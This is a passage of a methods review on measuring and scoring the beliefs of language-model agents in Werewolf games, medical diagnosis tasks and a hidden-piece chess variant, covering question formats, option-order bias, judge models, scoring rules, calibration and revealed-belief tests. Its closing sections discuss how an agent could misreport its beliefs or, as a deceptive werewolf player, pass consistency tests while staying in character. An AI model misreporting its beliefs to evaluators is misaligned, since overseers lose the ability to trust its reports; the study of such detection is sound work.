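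A paediatrician agent running on GPT-4o answered privately in three formats after successive encounters. In the first format, it chose a stance on whether an infection had triggered the illness, from "rejects" through "skeptical" and "neutral" to "believes". It was sceptical up to the tenth encounter and neutral at the fifteenth. In the second format, it listed possible diagnoses and named the most likely one, which was a viral throat infection after the first encounter, PANS after the second and PANDAS by the tenth. The third format combined the two by asking for a ranked list, then a stance, then a justification that reconciled them. The agent was again sceptical up to the tenth encounter, but chose "believes" by the fifteenth.

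The researchers think asking for diagnoses weakened the persona of a cautious paediatrician and let the model reason as an independent diagnostician, which they call "Sherlock mode". That is possible, but the answers in the first two formats conflict less than they seem to. PANS does not require an infection, and the most likely of ten diagnoses may be improbable, so an agent can rank PANDAS first and still doubt it. Asking for the probability of PANDAS in each format would have shown whether the agent's belief differed between them.

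The entangled format is better evidence, because it ends with the same stance question as the first format. The final answer was "neutral" in the first format and "believes" in the entangled one, a difference of one step. In another run, the researchers gave the agent a bulletin saying that the American Academy of Pediatrics recognised the syndrome as a research focus, and the agent's answer to the plain stance question also reached "believes" by the fifteenth encounter. So changing the format moved the final answer as far as this new information did. But the researchers report only one sequence of answers per format, and a single step could be ordinary variation between runs.

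Moore and colleagues also varied the order in which the child saw a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist. They ran each of six orders of 16 encounters three times and converted stances to a score from 0 to 10. The paediatrician's score tended to rise during the case. Of the first visits to each specialist, only those to the rheumatologist raised the score significantly, and it was lower when the child had seen the other two specialists but not the rheumatologist. The rheumatologist's own score was higher when the child had seen the neurologist before the psychiatrist than after.

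The order effect may reflect more than the influence of colleagues' opinions. The simulator reveals a test result only after a specialist requests the test, so changing the order of the specialists can put different evidence in the record. All the scores also come from the stance format, and nobody has checked whether the effect appears when the agent lists diagnoses instead.

### The order of the options

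If the experimenter always lists Ben first, as option A, Ada may choose him because of his position. The usual remedy is to rotate the list, asking a fresh copy of Ada each time, until every name has appeared once in every position, which takes five questions for five names. Ada may choose Ben all five times, under a different letter each time, but if she always chooses A, she names each player once and the experimenter learns nothing about whom she suspects.

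Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, use such rotations to separate two effects. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. Their product is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, a common overall measure of bias. A model with a flip rate of 0.4 and a skew of 0.05 gets the same overall score, 0.02, as one with a flip rate of 0.1 and a skew of 0.2, although the first changes its answer on four times as many questions.

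Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, reordering the options changed a model's answer mostly on questions where its top two options had similar probabilities. Order is therefore most likely to matter when an agent rates two suspects about equally likely, which is common in the games where researchers measure beliefs.

The two effects also need different corrections. One method estimates the model's preference for each letter and divides it out, which reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate. Another combines the model's probabilities for each order with those for the reversed order. It removed about a third of the flips, but partly by making the model settle on wrong answers. The share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 2.8 points. When eliciting beliefs, it is better to report that Ada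 chose Ben in three of five rotations than to combine the five into one confident answer.

The direction of the bias depends on the model. In tests with four options, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models favoured the first, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, warns that neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason first removes the bias. It concludes that varying the order is the only workable remedy when a company's interface returns only text.

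The problem may be smaller in recent commercial models. Ok and colleagues asked three of them general-knowledge questions and found no clear preference for any letter. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer 21% of the time when the order changed, but also 17% of the time when the order stayed the same. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two rates were nearly equal. Experimenters who rotate the list should also repeat one order, or they will count ordinary variation between runs as an effect of order.

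### Stated and next-token probabilities

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. When the answer options are fixed, an experimenter with access to these probabilities can use the ones for "Yes" and "No", or for each option's letter, instead of asking the model for a number. The two measures can differ widely.

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions about probability with how the same models completed text. In one case, they gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics implying that a healthcare worker called Sam had about an 11% chance of anxiety and a 15% chance of burnout. When asked for the chance of anxiety, the model put 99.96% of its probability on the correct option, 11%. But when completing a sentence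 that said Sam was "most likely to suffer from", it put 99.08% on "anxiety", the less likely of the two conditions.

This is an error, because burnout was more likely. But the 99.08% does not mean the model was 99% sure Sam had anxiety. After the words "most likely", a model that had done the sum should put almost all its probability on "burnout", even though burnout had only a 15% chance. Likewise, if Ada gives Ben a probability of 0.7 and everyone else less, the next-token probability of "Ben" as the top suspect may be close to 1. Asking a hundred copies for their top suspect has the same problem, since all of them might name Ben.

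The wording of the prompt also affects the next-token measure. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and changed only the text before them. The answers' average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a stated confidence. Whether token probability or stated confidence looks like the better guide to what a model believes therefore depends on the prompt. Stated confidence ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 70% of the time, while token probability did so 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% after the original prompt.

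Researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1, which hides any probability the model gave to other continuations. In Mondal and colleagues' medical scenario, this hidden share averaged 25% for one Mistral model, partly because the model tried to put the diagnosis in bold. If a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities of its first token are weak evidence of its conclusion, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out. *From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore reads token probabilities from models that do not reason and asks reasoning models to state their probabilities. This is practical, but a difference between the two groups may then come from the method of measurement rather than the models.

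### Open answers and judge models

An open question lets an agent raise things the experimenter did not think of, but an answer such as "Ben worries me, though Cleo has been quiet" must then be turned into data. Usually another language model, called the judge, does this by assigning the answer a label. Researchers often check the labels by having a second judge label the same text and reporting how often the two agree.

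Agreement between judges shows that the labels do not depend on which judge assigned them, but not that the labels are right. Two judges may both read "worries me" as a belief that Ben is a werewolf. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used judges to convert research agents' written reasoning into probabilities. The agents' beliefs looked overconfident with every judge tested, and the study attributes this to "the model or judge". Agreement between the judges could not show which was responsible, because the judges may share the same fault. High agreement can also arise by chance. If each judge independently labels 90% of answers "suspects Ben", they will agree 82% of the time.

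The effect of labelling errors on a belief rate is easy to calculate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the share *q*₁ of true cases that the judge labels correctly and the share *q*₀ of false cases that it labels correctly. If the true rate is *θ*, the expected labelled rate is

*p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)*θ* + (1 − *q*₀).

Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of the answers that express suspicion of Ben and 70% of those that do not. If 20% of agents express suspicion before a speech and 50% after it, the judge will report 42% and 60%. The judge more than doubles the first figure and shrinks the rise from 30 points to 18. Solving the equation for *θ* gives the corrected share, (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1). People have to label a sample of answers to estimate the judge's two error rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples,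 a 95% interval narrower than 10 points required about 200 labelled answers.

The correction fails if the judge's errors differ between the groups being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using one model's error rates to correct both could make the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. In a persuasion experiment, agents may hedge more after a speech than before it, so people should label samples from both stages. Even a perfect correction recovers only what human readers would have concluded from the text, and Ada may have left the main suspicion out of it.

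### Choosing a set of formats

For Werewolf, a sensible main measure is a probability for every living player, with the names in varying order and a separate option for having no basis for a view. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of the belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from many answers. A multiple-choice question with rotated options, including "cannot tell", is a useful check on the main measure. An open question, at least in pilot games, can show what the list of options is missing. Each question should go to a separate copy of Ada, because an answer in one format can influence the next, as may have happened with the entangled format. The experimenter should also choose the format for the main claim before the run, to avoid picking the most striking result afterwards.

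The formats can agree without giving identical answers. If Ada gives Ben a 0.45 probability of being a werewolf and everyone else less, she should name Ben as the top suspect but still answer "no" when asked whether he is a werewolf. Agreement about a change is usually more informative than agreement about a level, because a constant bias cancels out when the experimenter compares answers before and after a speech. If suspicion of Ben rises in all three formats, the order of the names or a judge's reading of hedged language is unlikely to have caused the rise. But all three answers come from the same model with the same instructions, so if Ben is a werewolf and stays in character even when asked privately, he may claim to suspect Cleo in every format.

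## Scoring reported beliefs against the truth

After collecting Ada's probabilities, the experimenter scores them against the players' real roles. An agent can do well on one score and badly on another, so the choice of score affects what a study can conclude.

### Accuracy, Brier score and log score

Suppose an agent has to say which of three suspects is guilty. It gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second suspect turns out to be guilty.

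Accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent's top suspect is guilty. This case counts as a miss, just as it would if the agent had given the first suspect 0.98. The Brier score uses the whole report by summing the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the guilty suspect and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and the score here is 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.14. The log score, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the guilty suspect, which here is −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

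| Report on suspects 1, 2 and 3 (2 is guilty) | Top suspect guilty? | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | Yes | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One third each | No top suspect | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | No | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | No | 1.94 | 4.61 |

The agent would have scored better by saying it had no idea. A single case is weak evidence because a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be wrong, so researchers average scores over many cases.

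For a yes/no question, researchers usually score only the probability of "yes", which gives half the value of the sum over both answers. Suppose Ada holds a probability *p* that Ben is a werewolf and reports *x*. Ada's expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when *x* = *p*, so the best report is the probability Ada actually holds. Economists use the same algebra, with the sign reversed, to set the payments they offer their subjects.

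Other plausible scores lack this property. If Ada's score were the probability given to the right answer, then with *p* = 0.7 a report of 0.7 would score 0.58 on average and a report of 1 would score 0.7, so exaggerating would raise the average score. Accuracy also lacks the property, as *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) points out, because it depends only on which answer is given the highest probability.

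The log score is also proper, but it has no upper limit. An agent that gives the guilty suspect a probability of 0 gets an infinite penalty, and agents that answer in whole percentages do sometimes say 0. The experimenter then has to replace the 0 with a small number. Using 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6 and 0.001 gives 6.9, so a few such answers can make the average depend on an arbitrary choice. This is a good reason to make the Brier score the main measure. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) calls the Brier score the canonical example of a strictly proper rule and traces it to a 1950 paper by Brier.

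### Does the agent care about its score?

As with payments to human subjects, the algebra implies an honest report only if the agent wants a good score and has no competing interest in what it reports. Suppose Ada also gains *bx* from sounding sure about Ben, perhaps because training favoured confident answers. Her best report is then *p* + *b*/2, so with *b* = 0.2 and a belief of 0.7, she should report 0.8.

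A model that is told it will be scored may not respond to the incentive. Yamin and colleagues gave their squared-error prompt to four models, and only Llama 4 Scout changed its answers much more than it did on a repeat of the standard prompt. Llama may have been responding to the incentive or only to the change in wording. The other three models may already have been reporting what they believed, or they may have ignored the incentive. A better test would announce a score that rewards exaggeration and check whether the reports become more extreme, though a model might also exaggerate because it took the announcement as a hint.

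*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to reason about their uncertainty by applying proper scoring rules to their stated confidence. Training on such a score changes a model's weights, so it can improve the reports whether or not the model cares about anything. Describing the score in a prompt does not change the weights. Experimenters who only prompt an agent can still use the Brier score to measure how good its reports are, but they can't cite the score as a reason to think the reports are sincere.

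### Calibration

An agent is well calibrated if the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true about 70% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the share of statements that were true. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

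A low calibration error does not show that an agent knows anything. When two of the five other players are werewolves, an agent that always answers 0.4 is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding how to vote. The Brier score does penalise this ignorance. Take all the cases in which an agent reports *x*, and let *f* be the share in which the player really was a werewolf. The average Brier score for those cases is

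(*x* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

The term on the left measures miscalibration. The term on the right is small only if nearly all or nearly none of the players given the same probability are werewolves. The agent that always answers 0.4 has a Brier score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another agent might give 0.8 to two players in each game and about 0.13 to the other three, when 70% of the first group and 20% of the second are werewolves. Its calibration error is 0.08, worse than the first agent's 0, but its Brier score is better, at 0.19.

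Calibration error is also biased upwards in small samples. With ten answers in a bin at 0.7, the observed frequency will differ from 0.7 by about 0.11 on average even if the agent is perfectly calibrated, because ten cases usually do not split exactly seven to three. A study with a few dozen answers can therefore report a sizeable error for a perfectly calibrated agent.

Agents in group experiments are often overconfident. In Karpov's Mafia games, for example, stated confidence was 89.6% and accuracy was 61.4%. Agents in a benchmark based on the game Among Us, however, had well-calibrated beliefs. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) measured what networked agents believed about a set of statements before they heard from each other. Average confidence was higher than accuracy in all four set-ups. In the one with randomly assigned roles, confidence averaged 0.83 and accuracy was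 0.64. But the researchers chose statements on which a medical model was likely to disagree with the others, and they warn that the results do not measure the models' general ability. Contentious questions tend to make agents look more overconfident than a random sample would, so a calibration figure applies only to the kind of question used to measure it.

### Measures for hidden-role games

Hidden-role games often have more than one guilty player, and researchers have adapted their measures to allow for this. In the Werewolf audit by Gao and colleagues, three of the nine players are werewolves. Gao and colleagues score their rule-based tracker of role probabilities rather than the agents' own answers, but an experimenter could compute the same measures from those answers.

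The top-1 hit rate is the share of decisions at which the player ranked most likely to be a werewolf is actually a werewolf. The top-2 hit rate is the share at which at least one of the two top-ranked players is a werewolf. Separation is the average werewolf probability given to the real werewolves minus the average given to everyone else.

| Who received the tracked beliefs | Top-1 hit rate | Top-2 hit rate | Separation |
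|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 68.6% | 82.5% | 0.356 |
| Village side only | 49.3% | 77.3% | 0.043 |
| Werewolves only | 89.9% | 89.9% | 0.803 |

The top row looks impressive mainly because it includes the werewolves, who know their teammates from the start. The village row is a fairer guide to what someone could infer from the game. With eight other players alive, a villager guessing at random would name a werewolf 37.5% of the time, and a random pair would include at least one 64% of the time. The tracker did only slightly better than chance.

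The village row also shows why a hit rate is not enough. A hit rate counts a top suspect with a tiny lead the same as one with a large lead. The tracker gave real werewolves a probability only about four points higher than it gave innocent players, so a villager who acted on its ranking would be treating a near tie as strong evidence.

The audit's definitions include entropy as a way to detect near ties, but the published results give no values for it. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated, so it is 1.10 for a uniform guess among three suspects and 0.80 for the report of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. That report did worse than the uniform guess despite its lower entropy, because entropy doesn't depend on who is guilty. Entropy is useful for deciding how much weight to give a belief before anyone knows the answer. Gao and colleagues tried telling agents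 more forcefully to follow the tracker's top suspect. Agreement with the tracker rose only from 25% to 28%, and the village side won 36% of games instead of 41%, a difference that could easily be chance with 80 games in each group. They suspect that the beliefs were often too evenly spread to be worth following.

### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

None of these measures applies directly to second-order beliefs. If Ada says there is a 0.6 chance that Cleo suspects Ben, the experimenter can score this only against Cleo's own report, as Karpov does, because the engine's log does not contain Cleo's suspicions. The tracker in the Werewolf audit avoids the problem by not modelling such beliefs.

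The resulting score combines the errors of two agents. Suppose Cleo's repeated answers about Ben have a standard deviation of 0.15, and Ada predicts their average perfectly. The average squared difference between Ada's prediction and a single answer from Cleo is still 0.15², or 0.0225. Asking Cleo many times and averaging the answers removes most of this error.

Averaging doesn't help if Cleo's answers are consistently wrong about what Cleo believes. If Cleo is a werewolf who stays in character in private, Ada may lose marks for correctly working out Cleo's real beliefs. Ada can also score well without having worked out anything about Cleo. When both run on the same model, Ada may predict Cleo's answer just by giving the answer that the model tends to give. An experimenter can check for this by asking a fresh copy of the model, which has seen only the public transcript, what Cleo believes.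 Only Ada's margin over that copy is evidence that Ada has learned something about Cleo from private information.

### A chess game with a hidden royal piece

An average over all of an agent's answers can hide errors at the moments that matter. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, looked for such errors in a chess variant. Each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. A player can make the first transfer on their fourth turn and the next one 15 moves after that. The software logs every transfer, so the experimenter can check a belief about the royal piece at any point in the game.

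On each turn, the model gave its move and, in the same response, listed the squares it rated most likely to hold the opponent's royal piece. It gave each square a probability and assigned the remaining probability to all other pieces. Its opponent was a simple program with a fixed strategy.

Joshi's main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in two batches of games, 80 in all. The model captured 62 pieces it had given a probability above 0.5 of being royal, and one of them was royal. Its Brier score at captures was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for a uniform prior, which gives every remaining enemy piece the same probability. Both scores are small because Joshi scores each capture as a yes/no question and the answer is nearly always "no". About 99% of the difference between the two scores came from high-confidence captures.

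Captures are not a fair sample of the model's beliefs, though. A piece the model can capture is less likely than others to be the hidden royal, and capturing the royal ends the game, so at most one capture per game can take it. The uniform prior is scored on the same captures, but this selection hurts its score little because it spreads its probability evenly across the pieces. A probability of 0.7 on a piece that turns out not to be royal adds 0.49 to the total, while a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.01.

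The result also doesn't show that false confidence led the model to make bad captures. The model made 91 captures on turns when it had named at least two candidate squares. The captured piece was on one of those squares only 24 times, about as often as chance would predict. In one game, the model assigned probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares and none to a third, then took the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the royal one, and the model won. A study that recorded only wins would have counted this game as a success, even though the model's reported belief was wrong.

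To avoid the selection effect, Joshi also scored every square the model named on every turn, except in the opening moves, when the rules guarantee that the king is still royal. The model still did worse than the uniform prior, by 0.059 in one batch and 0.070 in the other. An earlier analysis had included the opening moves and found no difference, because the easy answers offset the bad ones. The every-turn comparison is a better measure of the model's overall accuracy than the figure of 1 in 62, which comes from an unusual and unfavourable set of moments.

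The model may have had little evidence to use. Once transfers were possible, none of the methods Joshi tried against this opponent reliably beat the uniform prior, not even a program with full access to the game's internal state. The study therefore shows that the model claimed to know something it could not have known, when it should have spread its probability evenly. It doesn't show that the model missed available clues.

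The pattern was weaker in other models. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 confident captures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. With so few cases, only the gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically clear. All of these models are older than today's best. Flash-Lite had also come last of 15 models in a separate calibration test, so its results are a poor guide to how other agents would do.

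Joshi's study also shows that pilot tests can overstate how often a model will give usable answers. Flash-Lite gave a valid move and a valid set of probabilities in 89.3% of its responses to isolated positions, but in only 60.9% of its responses in real games. For a second model, the share fell from 53.6% to 12.4%. These figures measure usability rather than calibration, but they affect the calibration results, which exclude unusable answers. Flash-Lite's share of usable answers fell from 85.6% in its first 25 moves to 47.8% in the next 25. In a version with no hidden royal piece it fell to 65.7%, so the length of the game explains part of the decline. An average over usable answers therefore reflects the early game more than the late game, and researchers should report how many answers are missing at each stage.

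### Scoring changes in belief

Some checks on an agent's beliefs don't require knowing the truth. Suppose Ada gives a probability of 0.6 that Finn is a werewolf. Ada also gives a probability of 0.5 that Ben is a werewolf if Finn is one, and 0.3 if Finn is not. Ada's overall probability for Ben should then be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. If Ada says 0.7 when asked directly about Ben, the answers conflict no matter who the werewolves are. Yamin and colleagues ran this kind of test on language models' medical diagnoses. The models' answers were usually much less consistent than those of a statistical model trained on the data, and no language model was reliably the best.

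A related test measures whether an agent changes its belief by the right amount when it sees new evidence. It uses log-odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a hypothesis with probability *p*. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence should change the log-odds by ln(*r*), where *r* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Sobotka and colleagues had models play a simple game repeatedly against an opponent of one of two types. In an example from their prompts, the first type plays action A 28% of the time and the second type plays it 63% of the time. Suppose an agent gives each type a probability of 0.5 and the opponent plays A. The log-odds in favour of the second type should rise by ln(0.63/0.28) = 0.81, which raises that type's probability to 0.69. If the agent raises it only to 0.6, the log-odds rise by 0.41, half as much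 as they should.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the actual and ideal changes in log-odds over many such cases. A value of 1 means the changes are perfectly in proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. An agent that always moves exactly half as far as it should still gets 1, so researchers also report the slope of the line relating actual to ideal changes, which would be 0.5 for that agent. The coefficient complements the Brier score but can't replace it, because it measures only changes in belief, and an agent that starts with an absurd belief and updates it perfectly also gets 1.

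Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) introduced the coefficient in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* They preferred a correlation to an average error because they calculated the ideal changes from the model's own probabilities for each piece of evidence. If a model gave every word the same probability, its ideal and actual changes would all be zero, and so would its average error. In their main comparison of models with up to about 15 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5. The slopes were all between 0.29 and 0.49, so every model's beliefs moved less than half as far as its own probabilities implied.

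Sobotka and colleagues found that the coefficient declined as a game went on, both for beliefs that the models stated and for beliefs decoded from their activations. The decoded beliefs started closer to the ideal, but their coefficient had fallen to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of the repeated game, and by the third turn in a poker game and a hidden-identity game. In Llama 3.1 70B, the slope for decoded beliefs began near 1 and then fell, so the model increasingly underreacted to evidence. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, the coefficient for stated beliefs also declined, but more slowly.

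In the repeated game, the opponent's actions don't depend on earlier rounds, so an action A moves an ideal agent's log-odds by the same 0.81 in round 15 as in round 1. Its probability still moves less when it is already close to 0 or 1. The evidence from the other two games is harder to interpret because nobody knows exactly how likely a given bet or clue is under each hypothesis. The researchers took those likelihoods from the language models, so a falling coefficient in those games could mean that the agents' beliefs were drifting or that the likelihoods were becoming less accurate.

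An experimenter who wants to compute the coefficient from stated percentages should ask for decimal places. An agent at 99% that sees another A should move to about 99.6%. If it answers in whole percentages, it has to stay at 99% or jump to 100%, where the log-odds are infinite. When Sobotka and colleagues asked their open-weight models about the opponent's type, they avoided this problem by using the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer.

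The decline also matters for persuasion experiments. If agents underreact more as a game goes on, the same accusation against Ben will change Ada's stated belief less on the third day than on the first, even if it is equally good evidence both times. A researcher comparing an early speech with a late one could mistake the smaller change for a difference in how persuasive the speakers were.

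## Inferring beliefs from decisions

An agent's decisions are also evidence of what it believes, and an observer can use them without relying on what the agent says. A belief inferred from choices is called a revealed belief. The basic obstacle, which economists also met with human subjects, is that a choice depends on what the agent wants as well as what it believes, so the same choice fits many different beliefs.

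Suppose Ada has the deciding vote on whether to remove Ben. Removing a werewolf is worth *g* to Ada, removing a villager costs *c*, and sparing Ben is worth nothing either way. If Ada's probability that Ben is a werewolf is *p*, voting against him is worthwhile when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *g*).

The threshold is 0.5 if removing a villager is as bad as removing a werewolf is good. It rises to 0.75 if removing a villager is three times as bad, and falls to 0.25 if it is a third as bad. A vote against Ben could therefore come from a reckless player with a belief of 0.3 or a cautious one with a belief of 0.8. Similarly, an agent that sends money to a partner in a trust game may expect repayment or may just be generous.

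The difference between an agent's beliefs and its preferences matters for correcting its behaviour. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that doesn't ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may give a high weight to not bothering the patient, and these problems need different fixes.

An experimenter could get round this obstacle by stating the payoffs, for example by offering copies of Ada a bet that gains *r* points if Ben is a werewolf and loses one point if he isn't. An agent that only wants to maximise its expected points should accept when *p* is at least 1/(*r* + 1). If Ada's copies accept a gain of four points but decline a gain of two, their belief should lie between 20% and 33%. But this works only if Ada wants the points and nothing else, which is as doubtful here as it is with scoring rules. Yamin and colleagues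 therefore developed tests that don't require knowing what the agent wants.

### Testing reports without knowing preferences

The tests cover a broad class of roughly rational agents. Such an agent has a belief *P*(*θ*) about the state of the world *θ*, and gives a value *u*(*a*, *θ*) to taking action *a* in that state. It chooses the probabilities *q*(*a*) of its possible actions to maximise

Σₐ *q*(*a*) Σ_θ *P*(*θ*)*u*(*a*, *θ*) − *C*(*q*).

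The double sum is the expected value of the agent's choice, and *C* is a penalty that allows for imperfect choices. With one version of *C*, the agent usually picks the better action but sometimes errs. With another, it tends to stay close to a default policy, which many methods of training language models encourage. The experimenter doesn't have to know *u* or *C*, because if a report *is* the agent's belief, the report and the actions must meet two conditions whatever *u* and *C* are.

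Sufficiency requires the report to include all the information about the outcome that shows up in the agent's actions. Suppose an agent reports a 50% chance of guilt in each of 100 cases. When asked for verdicts in separate calls, it votes "guilty" in 50 cases, where 40 of the defendants are guilty, and "innocent" in the other 50, where 10 are guilty. The reports are perfectly calibrated, because half of the defendants are guilty. But an observer who also sees the votes can lower the average Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16 by giving 80% after a "guilty" vote and 20% after an "innocent" one.

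If the agent had thought that guilt was as likely as innocence in all 100 cases, its votes could have reflected only its preferences and chance, and about 25 people in each group would have been guilty. So the agent's votes drew on information that its reports left out. Yamin and colleagues show that the argument still holds for agents that dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random also meets the sufficiency condition, because its actions carry no information. Monotonicity rules out many such cases by requiring choices to shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. With two possible votes, the share of "guilty" votes must never fall as the reported probability of guilt rises.

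A third option makes this harder to check. A doctor who can defer a diagnosis may defer rarely when illness is very unlikely or very likely, and often when it is uncertain. The test therefore gives each action a value *d*(*a*) = *u*(*a*, 1) − *u*(*a*, 0), which is how much better the action is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. The average of *d* over the agent's choices must not fall as the reported probability rises. For example, "healthy", "defer" and "ill" might have values of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the doctor's choices shift from 90% "healthy" and 10% "defer" to 10% "defer" and 90% "ill", the average rises from 0.05 to 0.95. The true values are unknown, so a program looks for a set that makes the average rise at every step. If there is none, no preferences of this kind can reconcile the choices with the reports.

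### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to the diagnosis of structural heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic. They used 200 cases per task, with five repetitions, and let the models diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 pairings of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To gauge the size of these failures, the researchers calculated how much adding the model's action to its report reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition, as in the courtroom example, where the figure was 36%.

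| Model | Average reduction in error | Tasks with a reduction clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 1 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 1 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 3 of 4 |

The discrepancies were small on average for the strongest models, but not on every task. For example, on the heart disease task, adding the action reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek R1. The monotonicity results were better, with nine of the 16 pairings strictly monotone and six compatible with choices that stayed level between some groups of reports. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated monotonicity.

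Random variation in the reports may explain part of the failure on sufficiency. When the researchers repeated the same question, the reported probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.1. Each report is therefore an imperfect measure of the model's assessment, and an action taken in a separate call provides a second. Two imperfect measures usually predict the truth better than one, even if the reports are honest. Recalibrating the reports did not help, as one would expect, because it rescales the numbers without adding information.

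### Why an agent can pass and still misreport

Yamin and colleagues prove that an experimenter who knows nothing about an agent's preferences cannot test for more than these two conditions using only its reports, its actions and the outcomes. An agent that meets both behaves just as some roughly rational agent that sincerely holds the reported beliefs would, but an agent that does not hold them might also behave the same way.

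Suppose an agent always reports the square of its real probability, so that it says 0.49 when it believes 0.7. Anyone who knew the rule could recover the belief from the report, so the agent's actions add no information about it. Higher reports also correspond to higher probabilities. The agent therefore passes both tests, although every report between 0 and 1 is too low. Comparing the reports with outcomes would show that they were miscalibrated, but not whether the agent was misreporting its beliefs or had mistaken beliefs.

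A deceptive player can also pass the test. If Ben privately claims to suspect Cleo and votes accordingly, he passes as long as his votes reveal no information about the roles that is missing from his reports. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a player's reports are sincere, although a failure is strong evidence that they are incomplete.

Group games raise a further problem because they can violate the tests' assumption that an agent's preferences depend only on the action and the true state, and not on anything else the agent has observed. Without this assumption, any behaviour would pass, because the agent might simply like whatever it does in each situation. Suppose Ada likes voting with the majority, and the majority is right more often than Ada's own beliefs would suggest. Ada's votes will then contain information about Ben that is missing from an honest report, and an experimenter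 using the test will mistake Ada's taste for conformity for an unreported belief. The experimenter can reduce this problem by asking a copy of Ada how it would vote if it alone made the decision.

### Fitting one belief to many answers

Smolin and Wilder use a question of this kind. They cut off transcripts of Werewolf games between language models partway through and gave a model everything that one non-werewolf player had seen. They then asked the model to imagine that it was the final vote and decide whether to eliminate a particular player. This was one of 16 questions about each case. They used 500 cases from Werewolf, 500 on screening patients for kidney disease and 500 on forecasting the results of social science experiments.

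Three questions asked for a probability, as a number, a range or a point on a Likert scale. The other 13 asked for decisions. Apart from the plain vote, these came in sets of three that should be equivalent for an agent that maximises its expected score. In one set, for example, the first version told the model to vote against the player if the probability of guilt was at least 20%, the second offered a bet that gained four points if the player was a werewolf and lost one otherwise, and the third said that missing a werewolf was four times as bad as eliminating an innocent player.

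Smolin and Wilder treat all 16 answers as imperfect signs of one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They assume that a stated probability varies randomly around *z*, following a beta distribution with parameters *zφ* and (1 − *z*)*φ*, where a larger *φ* means less variation. For decision *j*, the probability of acting, for instance by voting against the player, follows

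logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) is the log-odds of *z*. Since *β*ⱼ has to be positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) = −*α*ⱼ/*β*ⱼ, so this gives its threshold. With *α* = 1.4 and *β* = 2, for example, the threshold is a belief of 0.33. The model acts about 20% of the time when *z* is 0.2 and 80% of the time when it is 0.5.

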